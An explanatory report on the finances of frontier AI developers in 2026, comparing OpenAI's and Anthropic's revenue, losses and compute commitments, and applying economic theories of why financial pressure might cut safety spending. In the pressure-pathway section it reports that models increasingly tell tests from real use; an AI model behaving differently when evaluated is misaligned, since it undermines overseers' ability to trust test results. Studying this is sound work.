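# Financial pressure on AI developers when revenue lags capability and spending

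## What does it mean for revenue to lag, and how could that affect safety?

A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and do office work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, get almost all their revenue from selling such models, while Google and Meta also have large advertising businesses. All four order computing capacity well before they know what customers will pay for the result, and through 2026 OpenAI in particular spent far more than it earned. The effect of such a shortfall on safety is unclear. A company short of money may sell sooner and test less, but its investors may also lose patience, in which case it would build less and more dangerous models would arrive later.

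### How a frontier developer spends and earns

The largest cost is computing, which is used for both training and serving models. Training produces a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips for weeks or months. Serving runs the finished model each time a user asks it something. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, gives the clearest view of how spending is split between the two. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.9 billion on computing, of which only $2.4 billion went on serving customers. The outlet estimates that training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least $5.9 billion. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving,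 and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and the fees it pays to cloud companies that resell its models.

So the current model earns more than it costs, and the developer spends the money on the next one. OpenAI's 2025 accounts show a similar pattern, but costs are higher relative to revenue. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, lists $13.1 billion of revenue against $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue (probably mostly serving), $5.7 billion for sales and marketing, and $19.2 billion for research and development, which normally includes researchers' pay as well as training.

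Developers also promise money they have not yet earned. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which left it with contracts for future years totaling about $895.4 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It must pay Google and Amazon minimum sums whether or not it uses the machines, but it can leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

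AI developers have three kinds of income. The first is subscriptions from individuals, although most users pay nothing. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The second is payments from businesses, which either subscribe or pay fees that rise with use, usually counted in tokens (fragments of words that a model reads or writes). The third is advertising, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier described advertising as an undesirable last resort, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

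News reports describe these finances in terms that are easy to confuse. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. When Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gave the figure in its title, Anthropic had booked about $11.5 billion in the whole second quarter, a pace of $46 billion a year. Both annual figures can be right, because the higher one extrapolates from a later, stronger period, but only the lower one is based on a full quarter's revenue. Comparing companies is harder still, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

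An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. OpenAI's was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $10 billion. A net loss also includes financing and accounting items, which can make it misleading. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that $72.4 billion of this reflected the rising value of instruments that convert into Anthropic shares, and that the operating loss was $693 million.

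Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it receives in a period. OpenAI was on course to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. In February the company had forecast $25 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which took the figure from internal documents. Cash burn can differ from operating loss because some expenses, such as shares granted to staff, use no cash. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same half-year in which it reported an operating loss, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

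### Why revenue can trail capability

Revenue can be said to lag capability when customers pay for less than the models could already do for them. The main reason for this lag is that a company has to reorganise its work before a capable model changes its results, and reorganising takes longer than buying a subscription. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 80% thought AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit. That 37% was about the same as a year before, even though the share of large companies deploying AI agents at scale had risen from 27% to 40%. The few organisations with large gains had redesigned their workflows around AI. These findings are respondents' own impressions, and customers' profits are only indirect evidence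 about developers' revenue. Still, a firm that sees no gain has a reason to limit its spending on AI, and about a fifth of respondents said that operating costs already constrained their use.

Many firms have not started using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used it between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms adopt sooner. Older Census figures are lower partly because the question was narrower. In November 2025, the Bureau stopped asking about use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about use in any business function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026).

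Competition also holds revenue down. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data according to which the price of processing text fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, and Epoch AI research that puts freely downloadable models only about four months behind the best closed ones. A Morningstar analyst quoted there argues, however, that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending if usage kept growing at its current pace. Developers also earn nothing from models that customers are not allowed to buy. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and that the company disabled them for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. Developers also choose to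 hold models back when they judge the risks too high.

Anthropic says that demand exceeds its computing capacity, so its sales are limited by a shortage of machines rather than of buyers. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) accepts that this helps explain the huge orders for capacity but doubts that adoption will keep pace with them, because many large companies still use AI for basic tasks that older models handle well enough. New capacity will bring in more revenue if machines are the limit, but will only add costs if customer demand is.

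### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

Revenue can lag behind the value of the work a model can do, or behind what the developer spends. Only the second gap can leave a developer unable to pay its bills. Suppose a model could do $100 worth of work for its users, who pay $30 for it. Revenue is then $70 below the value of the work regardless of what the developer spent, but the developer makes $5 if it spent $25 and loses $30 if it spent $60.

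Developers differ in how far their revenue lags their spending. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, while OpenAI's loss exceeded its revenue. But a developer whose revenue lags its models' capability can make revenue lag spending too, by ordering capacity on the expectation that revenue will soon catch up. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. For the industry as a whole, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites a late-2025 JPMorgan Chase estimate that the infrastructure planned up to 2030 would need about $650 billion a year of AI revenue to be worthwhile, against about $50 billion at the time. Revenue has grown a great deal since then, with OpenAI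 and Anthropic alone earning about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it would still have to grow several times over to reach $650 billion a year.

### From a shortfall to safety: two pathways

The pressure pathway is how a revenue shortfall could lead a developer to sell faster, test less or loosen its rules. Each step depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

1. Revenue falls below plan, and the developer runs short of cash. This assumes that it cannot cancel its bills and cannot cheaply raise more money. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, so one bad quarter would not leave it short. OpenAI, with its rate of cash burn, has less slack.
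2. Managers respond by hurrying out new products. This assumes that new products bring in money. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. The assumption can fail, though. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary that relays a Wall Street Journal report, has OpenAI's run rate stuck at about $50 billion from September to November after a cool reception for GPT-6.2.
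3. The hurry takes time, staff and computing away from safety work, or leads the company to permit uses that it used to forbid. This assumes that safety competes with sales for the same resources and that nobody outside insists on it. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report Anthropic's statement that it must divide limited funds between computing, talent and safety. The company also told investors that it believes the market will reward safe systems; if that is right, cutting safety would cost sales. Law offers limited protection here, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that most risk management by developers remained voluntary.
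4. Weaker safety work lets more harm through. This assumes that the missing work would have caught something. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a passed test less informative. Where a test would have missed the danger anyway, skipping it costs less than it seems to.

The pullback pathway starts from the same shortfall and passes through investors, whose withdrawal slows capability growth.

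1. Investors see the shortfall and doubt that they will get their money back. This assumes that they judge a developer by its revenue in the next few years more than by what its models might one day earn. Some did in October 2026, when valuations of Anthropic fell from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week of the company disclosing financial details, as Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports.
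2. Doubt makes money scarce or expensive. This matters only to a developer that needs outside money. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits, though Meta was itself seeking up to $95 billion from investors that autumn.
3. Scarce money means less computing. This assumes that the developer can still cut its orders, or that its suppliers stop building when they begin to doubt that it will pay.
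4. Less computing means slower progress. This assumes that computing drives capability more than new methods do. Developers are betting that it will remain important, in the judgement of Bengio and colleagues, who nonetheless thought it plausible that progress to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically.

Even if all four steps hold, slower progress makes AI safer only if somebody spends the extra time on safety work, and a company that is scaling back may lay off safety staff along with other employees.

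Contracts that a developer cannot cancel increase the pressure to rush products to market, because it owes the money however much customers spend. They also delay any pullback in development, because the machines it ordered keep arriving unless it defaults. A company can bring a launch forward by weeks, but a cut in orders placed 12 to 18 months ahead will take a year or more to affect its models. Rushing and cutting back can therefore happen at once, even inside one company, which might shrink its plans for 2028 while hurrying to sell what it has today. In that case, the added risk from rushing would probably come before any reduction in risk from slower development.

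### Speed may pay even when money is plentiful

Even developers with plenty of money may cut corners, because moving quickly can be lucrative. Some analysts cited by Wang and Soni say that no leading developer would slow down if doing so risked giving rivals an advantage, in an industry where a single release can change a company's valuation. In September 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its progress. The timing does not show that Anthropic skimped on testing, but with about $131 billion available, the company was not rushing to pay its bills. It will not slow down on its own, according to thezvi's reading of its prospectus. Some of the time pressure may not be commercial. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points to Anthropic's admission that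 models built with the help of other models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

If AI developers cut corners on safety because they are short of money, the worst conduct should appear at the companies closest to running out, and it should improve once they raise more. If they do so because moving fast is rewarded, rich companies should cut corners as readily as poor ones, most of all in a boom, and new investment would not slow them down.

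## How large is the gap between spending and revenue?

Of the leading developers, OpenAI has by far the largest gap between its spending and revenue. Its figures are also the least certain, because it is still privately owned and does not have to publish accounts. Outsiders rely on what its executives say and on reports by journalists who have seen its documents or spoken to people who know its finances. Anthropic had to file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and investors can sue if those accounts mislead them.

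The table shows the two companies' finances as of early December 2026. Figures marked "filed" come from Anthropic's SEC filings, those marked "company" from OpenAI's own statements, and those marked "press" from news reports.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | about $50 billion at the end of September (company) and again at the end of November (press) | $81 billion at the end of October (filed) |
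| Third-quarter revenue | $10 billion (press) | $17 billion (filed) |
| Third-quarter operating loss | about $13.5 billion (press) | $567 million (filed) |
| Third-quarter adjusted operating result, which leaves out share-based pay | loss of $10.9 billion (press) | profit of $2.5 billion (filed) |
| Cash flow | burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, both forecasts (press) | $6.6 billion received from operations, January to September (filed) |
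| Money in hand at the end of September | more than $130 billion "on its balance sheet" (company) | $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, before the share sale (filed) |
| Compute commitments | about $750 billion by the end of the decade (press) | $900.9 billion up to 2045, about half of it before 2031 (filed) |

### OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing for now

OpenAI's November run rate was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (2026). That implies an outlook of around $62 billion. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so a popular release can raise it quickly, as GPT-6 did in September, and a disappointing one can leave it flat.

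OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, roughly 50% more than in the second (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*). If its run rate stays flat at $50 billion a year, it would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. Its reported growth rates imply revenue of about $22 billion for the first nine months, so the total for 2026 would be about $35 billion, which is what OpenAI now expects. The target for 2027 is harder to reach. OpenAI has told investors that revenue will triple to about $105 billion that year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*), which would require the run rate to average more than twice its November level over the year.

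On 29 September, a source told Reuters that OpenAI's revenue run rate was approaching $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later put the end-of-September figure at close to $50 billion. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* attributes the higher number to investors' own calculations and gives two explanations for the error.

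One explanation is that investors compared OpenAI with Anthropic without adjusting for how each counts sales made through cloud partners. Anthropic counts these sales in full, and counting OpenAI's the same way makes its revenue look larger than it does on OpenAI's own books. The other, simpler explanation is that investors added 70% growth to an August estimate of $40 billion, although the growth was measured from early July and the estimate already included part of it. The figures fit this second explanation well, since OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was worth about $27 billion a year, and 70% growth from just above that level gives $50 billion. Under either explanation, OpenAI never had the $20 billion of sales that it appeared to lose in the autumn.

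Reports of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss differ, at $10.9 billion and about $13.5 billion. The lower figure is adjusted, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*, while the higher one, from the Financial Times, includes share-based pay, which probably explains most of the difference. Share-based pay uses no cash, so the lower figure is a better guide to how fast OpenAI is spending cash, but it is a real cost to existing owners, whose stakes shrink. On the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. The total loss still grew slightly, because revenue grew faster than the loss per dollar fell.

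### How long OpenAI's money would last

OpenAI said that it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. Dividing that by this year's expected cash burn gives a rough runway, meaning the time before the money runs out:

$130 billion ÷ $45 billion a year ≈ 2.9 years, or until the summer of 2029.

This assumes that OpenAI can spend all of the $130 billion, but the balance-sheet figure may include assets that would take time to sell as well as cash. It also assumes that the burn stays at $45 billion a year, which OpenAI does not expect. In a July presentation, it forecast negative free cash flow (roughly the same thing as cash burn) of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, as reported by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027 leaves $193 billion for the last three years, an average of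 $64 billion a year. On that path the money would run out in early 2029, a few months sooner than the simple sum suggests. The July total may also be out of date, since OpenAI has raised its forecast for 2026 by about 80%.

Revenue matters more than any of this. If OpenAI missed its 2027 revenue forecast by 20%, about as much as it is missing its current target, it would bring in $21 billion less. Unless it cut costs, it would burn around $60 billion that year instead of $40 billion and run out of money in late 2028.

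The calculation also leaves out new money. OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round in December, and it plans to borrow. But Dina notes that it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. OpenAI could also spend less, most easily by ordering less computing capacity for future models. It would have to act long before it ran out of cash, because the suppliers building its data centres need to believe it will still be paying them several years from now.

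Those suppliers are owed a great deal more than $130 billion. OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, this comes to

$750 billion ÷ 4 ≈ $188 billion a year, or 3.75 times the current run rate.

The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because it sets future bills against present revenue. The July presentation projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $105 billion in 2027 to that level, OpenAI would take in about $850 billion over the four years, enough to pay for the computing but not for much else. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year, it would take in $200 billion. OpenAI's contracts therefore make sense only if its sales grow about sevenfold in four years. The bills are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because suppliers deliver capacity in stages,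 so those for 2027 are probably smaller than those for 2030.

OpenAI's cash burn understates its financial obligations. Stan points out that the company's projected burn to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, while its projected spending on computing and infrastructure was $856 billion, far above the $600 billion it had given investors in February. Part of that increase may come from adding infrastructure to the category. Projected burn can fall while projected spending rises because partners finance much of the construction. They pay for the buildings and chips now and presumably recover the cost from OpenAI in later years, which reduces its burn today but increases its future fixed bills.

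### Why Anthropic lost $80.7 billion and gained cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 had grown to $104 billion by the end of September, but its operations brought in more cash than they used.

The explanation is how Anthropic raised money. Backers such as Amazon and Google lent it billions through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Accounting rules treat the notes as a debt, which grows as the shares behind it become more valuable. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion. If the company's value triples, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss without paying out any cash. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) reports that as Anthropic's valuation climbed, the yearly charge for these notes and similar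 instruments rose from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, then reached $72.4 billion in just the first half of 2026. A company in trouble would instead record a gain, because a falling valuation makes the notes worth less.

By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding and had used less than $10 billion of it, as thezvi observes. Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). Its operating cash flow for the first nine months was $6.6 billion, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra's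 *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile based on the filings.

Anthropic's operating cash flow excludes capital expenditure, so it looks better than a measure that includes it, such as OpenAI's cash burn. Between June and September, Anthropic's operations brought in about $2.7 billion, but its cash and short-term investments rose by only about $0.2 billion. The rest presumably went on equipment and other investments. Anthropic was therefore close to breaking even in cash terms during the third quarter, while OpenAI was burning billions a month.

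### How a third-quarter loss can also be a profit

In the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, of $974 million. In the third it went back to an operating loss, of $567 million, but also reported an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay and charitable contributions that Anthropic did not make in cash. About $2 billion of the difference came from a programme under which it matches donations, and the remaining $1.1 billion or so must be mostly share-based pay:

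$2.5 billion − $2.0 billion − $1.1 billion ≈ −$0.6 billion.

Anthropic's adjusted profit is the better measure of whether it can pay its bills, because neither of the excluded costs used cash. It is also fairer to compare with OpenAI's adjusted loss. The companies may not make identical adjustments, but small differences in method hardly matter when one has a 15% profit and the other a 109% loss.

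Even the adjusted margin was down from 19% in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity that it had rented at short notice, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Such capacity costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead, and Anthropic expects to use more of it in the near term because customers want more than its own machines can supply. Excess demand therefore reduces such a developer's margin, whereas OpenAI's problem in the autumn was that customers did not increase their spending as planned. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company estimated that price cuts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

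Anthropic estimated in the filings that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than the company's operating loss of $1.3 billion for the period. This revenue bears directly on safety, although some of these customers will have broken commercial terms that have nothing to do with it. Removing all of them would have roughly doubled the loss, even after subtracting the cost of serving them.

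### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's total commitments are larger than OpenAI's but run over a much longer period. Its filing of 10 November put them at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The amount due that year is less than the $81 billion revenue run rate Anthropic had reached by the end of October. About $447.5 billion is due before 2031, which averages at most $112 billion a year over four years, or 1.4 times the run rate, compared with 3.75 times for OpenAI. The remaining commitments run to 2045 and average about $30 billion a year.

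The total includes some money that Anthropic may never pay and omits some that it probably will. Its deal with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expected in December, according to its prospectus as quoted by Hindustan Times (2026). If the $70.7 billion due in the coming year includes this contract in full, more than 40% of it is for capacity that Anthropic could give up at 90 days' notice. Anthropic plans to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. The total excludes these plans because the deals do not fix a dollar amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO* (2026).

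Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. At the end of September, it had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about a fifth of what it must pay for computing and infrastructure within a year. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. A developer's finances can therefore look healthy for several quarters before its income falls without its bills falling too. Understanding AI argues that Anthropic will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments, and that it could struggle if demand for products such as its coding assistant is close to saturation.

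For now, Anthropic has plenty of cash to cover a bad year. In November, the company and some of its existing owners sold $81.3 billion of shares in the largest stock-market debut on record, and the company sold another $26 billion to business partners such as Nvidia and Google, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. After fees and the existing owners' share, Anthropic should have more than $230 billion.

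### Developers with other businesses

Google does not depend on selling AI models. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of $132 billion on revenue of $403 billion in its last financial year, according to Fortune (2026). That profit is almost three times OpenAI's cash burn for 2026. Google also earns money when a rival grows, because Anthropic has committed to pay it about $121 billion for computing.

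Such profits do not always cover the cost of building, though. A company pays for its own data centres when it builds them, but accounting rules spread the cost over the years it uses them, so it can report a healthy profit and still need outside money. Meta hoped to raise $95 billion by selling shares in the autumn of 2026, the most it had ever sought that way, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The same article reports that SpaceX agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers.

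SpaceX's position is unusual. It owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and has a rocket business and the $75 billion it raised when it listed in June. Anthropic alone would pay it $3.1 billion a month for computing, or about $37 billion a year. SpaceX can therefore make money from its data centres even if few people pay for Grok, but only while Anthropic remains a customer.

### Which developers have a shortfall?

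If revenue stopped growing at both OpenAI and Anthropic, four years of sales at their latest run rates, plus the money they already have, would give OpenAI about $330 billion and Anthropic about $555 billion. OpenAI would be $420 billion short of its compute commitments before paying any staff. Anthropic could meet its commitments up to the end of 2030 and have a little over $100 billion left, or about $27 billion a year, for everything else. Its other cash costs were running at roughly $18 billion a year in the third quarter, so it would cover them, though not comfortably, and the planned purchases of Google and AMD chips could use up what remained.

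By this measure, OpenAI has a shortfall and needs either rapid growth or patient investors to cover it. Anthropic doesn't have one, but it has committed to spending that would create one if its sales fell, or if it kept ordering capacity and sales didn't keep up. Google has no shortfall. Meta and SpaceX are spending more than their businesses bring in, or at least raising money as if they were, but neither needs its AI models to sell well next year to survive.

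OpenAI is therefore the developer most likely to change its behavior for lack of cash, and even OpenAI has at least two years before its money runs out. It hopes to list on the stock market in 2027, so any pressure it faces in late 2026 comes more from needing to persuade investors that growth will resume than from unpaid bills.

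## Why would financial pressure lead a company to spend less on safety?

A company that is short of money has to cut something, but safety is not obviously the first thing to cut, because an accident can cost far more than the test that would have prevented it, and a poor company can least afford one. Economists have several explanations of why owners or managers might cut safety anyway. Rose (1990) surveyed them in *Profitability and Product Quality* before studying airline accidents, and called them "only suggestive" because they explain how money could affect safety but not how much it does. Most of them also depend on conditions that an AI developer meets only in part if it is funded mainly by selling shares and has committed to huge payments for computing.

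### When outside money costs more than a company's own

A company that has used up its own cash may turn down projects, including safety tests, that it would have carried out with its own money. Economists call this limit a financing constraint. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) argued in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* that many companies face one. Investors who cannot tell good projects from bad ones demand a higher return on both. Selling shares also brings fees, which in the early 1970s took about 14% of the proceeds of the smallest American offerings and 4% of the largest. In perfect capital markets, where investors know everything that managers know, a company's cash balance would not affect its safety spending, because someone would fund any test that prevented losses greater than its cost. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved a general version of this result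 in 1958.

Fazzari and colleagues tested the idea on American manufacturers. If outside money were cheap, a company could raise some in a bad year, and its investment would not follow its cash flow. They found that investment did follow cash flow, and more closely at companies that reinvested nearly all their earnings than at mature companies that paid high dividends. Critics objected that strong cash flow might reflect good prospects, which would lead any company to invest more. Fazzari and Petersen, in *Working capital and fixed investment*, replied with evidence on working capital, the money a company ties up in stocks of goods and bills its customers have not yet paid. Good prospects should raise spending on both working capital and machinery, but they found that companies that put more into one put less into the other, as they would if both drew on a limited pool of cash.

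Safety spending seems especially vulnerable to cuts under financial pressure. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that its benefits arrive slowly, and that serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to show investors what the spending achieved. In their data on American workplaces, a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's debt relative to its assets was associated with about 5.6% more injuries the following year. They also mention an argument for the opposite effect, based on work by the economist Michael Jensen, that debt can force managers to run a company more efficiently, and that a more efficient company may have fewer accidents.

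OpenAI could well face a financing constraint, since it is large but neither mature nor easy to value. Anthropic does not face one now, after its share sale. The theory is also an awkward fit for AI developers because testing a model probably costs little compared with building it. If OpenAI spent $500 million a year on testing (an invented figure), cutting all of it would cover about four days of its 2026 cash burn. Safety research that uses a lot of computing costs more, but a developer that has to pay for its machines regardless saves no money by cancelling the research. Cancelling it frees the machines for training or for customers, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra capacity would earn.

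### Improvements that mostly benefit creditors

Owners may refuse to pay for safety even when they have the cash. Suppose a company owes 100 and its assets are worth 92. A safety improvement would cost 10 and prevent losses of 15. If the owners put in the 10, the company will be worth 107, of which the creditors take 100 and the owners get 7. The owners lose 3, even though the improvement is worth 5 more than it costs, because the first 8 of the benefit goes to the creditors.

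Myers (1976), in *The Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, a working paper that he published in a journal the following year, set out this problem, now known as debt overhang. In his simplest case the company has no other assets, and its owners invest only if

V > I + P,

where V is the value of the investment, I is its cost and P is the debt. Without debt they would invest whenever V exceeded I. Myers was thinking mainly of opportunities for growth, but he counted maintenance, research and staff training among the investments that owners might skip.

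There has to be a risk that the creditors won't be repaid in full, and the debt has to fall due after the company makes its decision. If it fell due earlier, the owners would either pay it off or lose the company to the creditors, and whoever then owned the company would want the improvement. Creditors cannot easily require the investment in the loan contract, because they depend on management's estimate of its value. Long and Malitz add that such contract terms work less well when a company's opportunities are intangible, as most of an AI developer's are.

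The textbook theory of debt overhang fits a developer funded by shareholders badly, because the developer owes lenders little. Its commitments to buy compute resemble debt only to the extent that it has agreed to pay more than the compute will earn. A contract to pay $100 for machines that will earn $120 is an asset, but if the machines will earn only $70, the contract is a burden of $30, and part of any new shareholders' money would go to suppliers. OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments would become such a burden if its sales grew far less than it is counting on. But shareholders would then be reluctant to fund anything, including the training of new models, and the theory doesn't explain why a small testing budget would be cut most.

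### Gambling with creditors' money

Debt can also change which risks a company's owners want to take. For example, a developer might have to choose between finishing a model's tests and releasing it early. If it finishes testing, it will have assets of 105 for certain. If it releases early, it has an equal chance of ending up with 140 or, if something goes wrong, 40, which is 90 on average. Testing is better for the company as a whole, but it may be worse for the owners if the company owes enough, because creditors are paid first and the owners do not have to cover any shortfall.

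| | Owners expect | Creditors expect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owes 100, finishes testing | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| Owes 100, releases early | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Owes 20, finishes testing | 85 | 20 | 105 |
| Owes 20, releases early | 70 | 20 | 90 |

With debts of 100, early release gives the owners 40 half the time and nothing the other half. On average, they get 15 more than they would by testing, even though the company loses 15, because the creditors lose 30. With debts of 20, the creditors get their money back either way, so the owners bear the whole loss and prefer to test. The owners prefer early release when debts exceed 70.

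Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the general form of this calculation, in which the owners' gain equals what they take from creditors minus the fall in the company's value. This risk shifting works only if the owners choose the project after they have borrowed and the creditors cannot stop them. Creditors who expect the gamble will lend less. In the example, they would lend only 70 in return for a promise of 100, and the owners would bear the loss of 15 themselves. The owners would then be better off if they could commit themselves to testing. Loan terms can partly commit them, but Jensen and Meckling thought that terms strict enough to protect creditors completely would have to cover most of what a company does.

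Shareholders in a company with little debt are like the owners who owe 20. Anthropic's shareholders, for example, would bear most of the loss if a reckless release destroyed the company's value. Risk shifting is therefore a poor explanation for how today's developers behave. It would fit better if a developer's valuation collapsed while its compute contracts stayed in force, because its suppliers would then be in the creditors' position. Owners also have less to gain at a lender's expense when the lender's note converts into shares, as Amazon's and Google's Anthropic notes did, because the lender then benefits from any gains too.

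The example assumes that early release is a bad bet for the company. If success were worth 200 instead of 140, early release would average 120, and the owners would choose it even without debt. New money from shareholders would not change that choice.

### Harm greater than the company could pay for

The example also leaves out harm to outsiders. Courts can make a company pay for such harm, but only up to the value of its assets. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this limit weakens the incentive to take care. One of his illustrations is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

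Suppose that $1 billion of tests would cut the chance of a $500 billion accident from 1.5% to 0.5%. The tests would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But a company with $50 billion of assets could pay only $50 billion after the accident, so the tests would reduce its expected payout by $0.5 billion, which is less than they cost, and it skips them. Under strict liability, where the company must pay for any harm it causes, it will test only if it has more than $100 billion to lose. Under negligence, where it must pay only if it was careless, about $67 billion is enough, because testing shows care and so removes the whole 1.5% risk of having to pay.

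Shavell's general result is similar. Under strict liability, companies with very few assets take no care, and above some level care rises with assets. Under a negligence rule, companies start to take full care at a lower level of assets than under strict liability. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn (2002) observes that Shavell's comparison treats care as effort instead of money. Victims can't claim money that the company has already spent on care, which makes care slightly cheaper for the company, though the difference is small when accidents are rare.

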